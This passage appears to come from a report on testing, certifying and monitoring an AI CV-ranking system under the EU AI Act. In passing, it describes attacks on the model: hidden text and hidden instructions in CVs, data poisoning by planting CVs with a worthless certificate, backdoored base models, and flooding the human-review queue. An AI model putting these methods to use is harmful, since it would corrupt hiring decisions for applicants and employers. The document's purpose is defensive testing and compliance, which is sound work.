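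### Testing the fallback plan under attack

A fallback plan supports the case for release only if it works during an attack. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) classes red-teaming and deliberate fault injection as tests, but it classes human fallback as a control, which an assessor verifies by checking that the mechanism exists. An assessor who did only that could approve a handover procedure that nobody had tried on a tampered CV.

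The ranking system needs three kinds of fallback. It should leave a file unranked if the text extractor fails. It should hand an application to a recruiter if the extracted words differ from those visible on the page. If the engineers suspect the model itself, for example after finding a backdoor, the system should revert to fixed rules. It could check for any licence the job legally requires and put the remaining applications in random order.

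The model's own confidence is a poor trigger for any of these. A successful attack often makes the model more confident, so a rule that hands over only uncertain cases would miss the attack.

The test should follow each tampered CV to the final decision. Suppose 20 of 400 tampered CVs reach the interview range and the system hands 18 of them to recruiters. The other two get through automatically, which is within the evasion limit of three. But if the recruiters see the model's high scores and invite four of the 18, the total is six and the system fails. The checklists in *Auditing AI systems in practice* recommend training reviewers to resist automation bias, the tendency to follow the machine, but hiding the score is probably more dependable.

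Attackers can also target the fallback. If somebody uploads 1,000 files that trigger a handover, and each takes five minutes to read, the recruiters face 83 hours of work. The engineers should fill the queue in a test and check that the system doesn't start ranking suspicious files automatically to clear it. They should also attack the fixed rules and any older model kept as a backup, which may contain the same backdoor if it was built on the same download.

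### The EU route to market

For a recruitment system, the provider's route under the AI Act has four main steps:

1. **Write the technical documentation.** It must demonstrate compliance and give authorities enough clear information to assess it. It includes the test methods, the robustness metrics, and dated and signed test reports. The European Union now allows small and mid-sized firms to provide these details in a simplified way, on a form that the Commission must supply.
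2. **Carry out the conformity assessment.** Under the internal procedure in *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, the provider checks its quality management system, examines its own documentation against the Act's requirements, and verifies that its development process and monitoring match what it wrote.
3. **Sign the declaration of conformity.** The provider must keep it available to the authorities for ten years, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 47 EU Declaration of Conformity*. By signing, it assumes responsibility for compliance, and it must keep the declaration up to date, as a later paragraph quoted by activeMind.legal states.
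4. **Register the system in the EU database** and apply the CE marking.

An assurance case would help an authority see which test supports which requirement, though the Act doesn't require the documentation to take that form.

The European Commission's *Article 43* page shows which systems need an outside assessor. Providers assess their own systems in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment. In the eighth, biometrics, providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or, where these exist, the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a member state has authorised to make such assessments. AI in products that EU safety law already regulates follows the assessment procedure for those products.

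Oddly, when there is no standard, a biometrics provider must use an outside assessor, but a recruitment provider still assesses itself, with less guidance than a standard would give.

The provider must also give deployers instructions for use. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, these must cover the tested levels of robustness and cybersecurity, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels, human oversight measures, maintenance and any changes planned in advance. The company's recruiters need more detail than "tested for robustness". They need to know that the tests covered white text in PDF and Word files but not scanned pages, and that they should read any flagged CV without looking at its score.

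### How far to trust self-assessment

The legislators justified self-assessment partly on the grounds that outside certifiers had limited experience with AI systems that are not part of regulated products. Another argument is that the company has the archive, the training code and knowledge of how applicants behave, and accepts legal responsibility by signing the declaration. Compulsory outside assessment could also create long queues, since member states have been slow to set up their assessment frameworks, as the European Union acknowledges.

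Self-assessment is hardest to justify for robustness. A company can check its own access logs fairly reliably, but the strength of a claim that attacks fail depends on how hard someone tried to make them succeed, and a team that wants to release the system has little reason to keep trying. Even well-intentioned teams can miss attacks. Tramèr and colleagues weakened defences that their inventors had already tested with adaptive attacks.

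The internal procedure does little to correct this, because its three checks concern documents and processes, and none requires anyone to repeat an attack. CEN-CENELEC's draft risk-management standard requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, so it doesn't fill the gap.

Outside assessment doesn't guarantee quality either. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and carries out surveillance afterwards. The body can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, but if it has no staff who can attack a language model, it might miss the same weaknesses as the provider.

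A self-assessed robustness claim should therefore count for little unless outsiders have attacked the system and the report describes what access and time they had and where they failed. The company can arrange this voluntarily. The Commission can also extend outside assessment to recruitment and the other self-assessed areas, considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

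### What ends the validity of a pass

Chen and Das (2023), in *AI Maintenance*, compare robustness testing to car maintenance, because engineers can repair a model and later find it broken again. The comparison supports regular inspection. Unlike a car, a model does not wear out with use, but its robustness results can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because attackers learn new methods.

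| Change | Evidence that expires | Minimum response |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly retraining | All attack results for the old model | Repeat the attacks on the new model and scan it |
| New base model | Nearly everything, including the poisoning experiment | Rebuild the case and make a new conformity assessment |
| New data source, such as a job board | The estimate of how many CVs an attacker could plant | Revise the threat model and repeat the poisoning experiment at the new dose |
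| New text extractor or file type | Evasion and hidden-text results | Repeat the tests on complete files |
| A newly published attack | The claim that testers tried the strongest known methods | Try it within days; stop using the affected function if it works |
| Scores shown to applicants | The assumption that attackers get little feedback | Repeat the tests with attackers who see a score after each try |

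The conformity assessment expires after a *substantial modification*. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. A recital quoted by DATUREX gives a change of software architecture as an example, so the table lists a new base model as requiring a new assessment.

The company's safest course is to describe the yearly retraining in the first assessment, including its data sources, tests and limits. The company can then argue that a retraining within those limits was planned. If the retrained model fails the tests, the company can't use the plan to justify releasing it.

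### Monitoring and the feedback loop

Providers must base their monitoring after release on a written plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The European Union has given the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template, only three months before the duties apply to recruitment systems.

For the ranking system, engineers can track the share of CVs with hidden text, the number of handovers, and phrases that suddenly become more strongly linked to high scores. They can also upload twenty known tampered CVs each month for a fictitious vacancy. This would show if a filter had stopped working after a software update, but the engineers must keep those CVs out of the training archive.

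The feedback loop needs its own controls. Suppose an agency has planted 50 invited CVs with its worthless certificate and sells the certificate to 40 weak candidates. In the earlier invented experiment, this number of planted CVs lifted 38% of weak candidates into the interview range. If recruiters invite them, the archive gains about 15 more invited CVs with the certificate and 25 rejected ones. The invitation rate for the certificate is then

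(50 + 15) ÷ (50 + 40) ≈ 72%

compared with 10% for all applicants. The next model will therefore probably favour the certificate too, even if the agency plants nothing more.

Adding interview results to the archive helps, but not enough. Even if all 15 candidates do badly and the company records them as unsuitable, the rate is still 50 ÷ 90, or about 56%. The engineers have to find the certificate and remove it from the training text.

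To find errors of this kind, recruiters could read 5% of applications, or 250 a year, in random order and without seeing the model's scores. If the model regularly rates candidates from one agency much higher than these recruiters do, somebody should investigate. The blind decisions are also better training data than decisions made from a ranked list, because the model hasn't influenced them.

### Rollback and incident reporting

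The company should keep the previous model, its text extractor and its settings together, and practise switching back to them. Rollback doesn't undo decisions already made, so recruiters should re-rank applicants for open vacancies and reconsider recently rejected applicants. If the older model has the same weakness, they should use the fixed rules instead.

Engineers must preserve the compromised version. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider that has reported a serious incident must investigate and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The company can comply by saving an exact copy with its logs, informing the authorities, and then sending new applications to the older model.

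A report is due as soon as the provider establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider, or the deployer where applicable, becomes aware of the incident. If engineers discover in April that a backdoor has affected rankings since the previous June, the 15 days run from the discovery in April. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider may send an incomplete report first.

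Deciding what counts as serious is harder. One undeserved interview almost certainly doesn't count, but an insider's tampering that makes the model reject women could, because serious incidents include breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act as vague about this threshold. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early-warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. One employer might see only a few strange rankings, but an authority with reports from twenty employers could recognise the same CV template in all of them. The company should therefore keep an internal record of smaller incidents too, and decide in advance who judges whether to report one.

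### A schedule for the yearly retraining

If the company wants a new model in June, the work could go as follows:

| When | Work | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| All year | Record sources, decisions and the rank each recruiter saw; monitor the live system | A serious incident, or a known attack that starts working |
| January | Update the threat model; freeze a copy of the archive, leaving out applications that still lack interview results | Records with no matching upload |
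| February | Clean and audit the data; fix the pass marks and hire outside testers | An unexplained group of suspicious records |
| March | Run the poisoning experiment; train the new model and scan it | A failed limit or a confirmed trigger |
| April | Test evasion, hidden instructions and the fallback plan | A failed limit |
| May | Run the new model alongside the old one without showing recruiters its rankings; update the assurance case | Large differences that nobody can explain |
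| June | Approve the release, update the declaration if necessary, switch models and practise a rollback | A rollback that fails |

If the new model misses its release date, the old one can stay in use only while it still passes tests against current attacks. The engineers should therefore run April's tests on both models. The person who approves the release should also be able to choose the fixed rules instead of either model. Otherwise, if both fail, the deadline will put pressure on the company to accept the one that failed less badly.

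### Approving planned changes in advance

American medical-device regulation handles planned changes more formally. A manufacturer can submit a *predetermined change control plan* to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its application to market a device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

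Similarly, under Article 43 of the AI Act, changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them in the initial assessment. But the recital describes such learning as automatic adaptation, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a model that engineers retrain once a year. The FDA's approach covers both manual and automatic updates.

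The larger difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer can rely on it, whereas a recruitment company in the EU writes and assesses its plan alone. FDA review makes it harder for manufacturers to choose convenient limits, but a similar review for every employer with a ranking tool would be slow and expensive.

Advance approval suits accuracy better than resistance to attack, because a manufacturer can specify today how accurately next year's model must detect a tumour, but nobody can list next year's attacks. If the job-application company adopted a plan approved in advance, the plan should set the limits on harm and the amount of testing, such as five days of work by two new outside testers, and let the testers choose the attacks each year.
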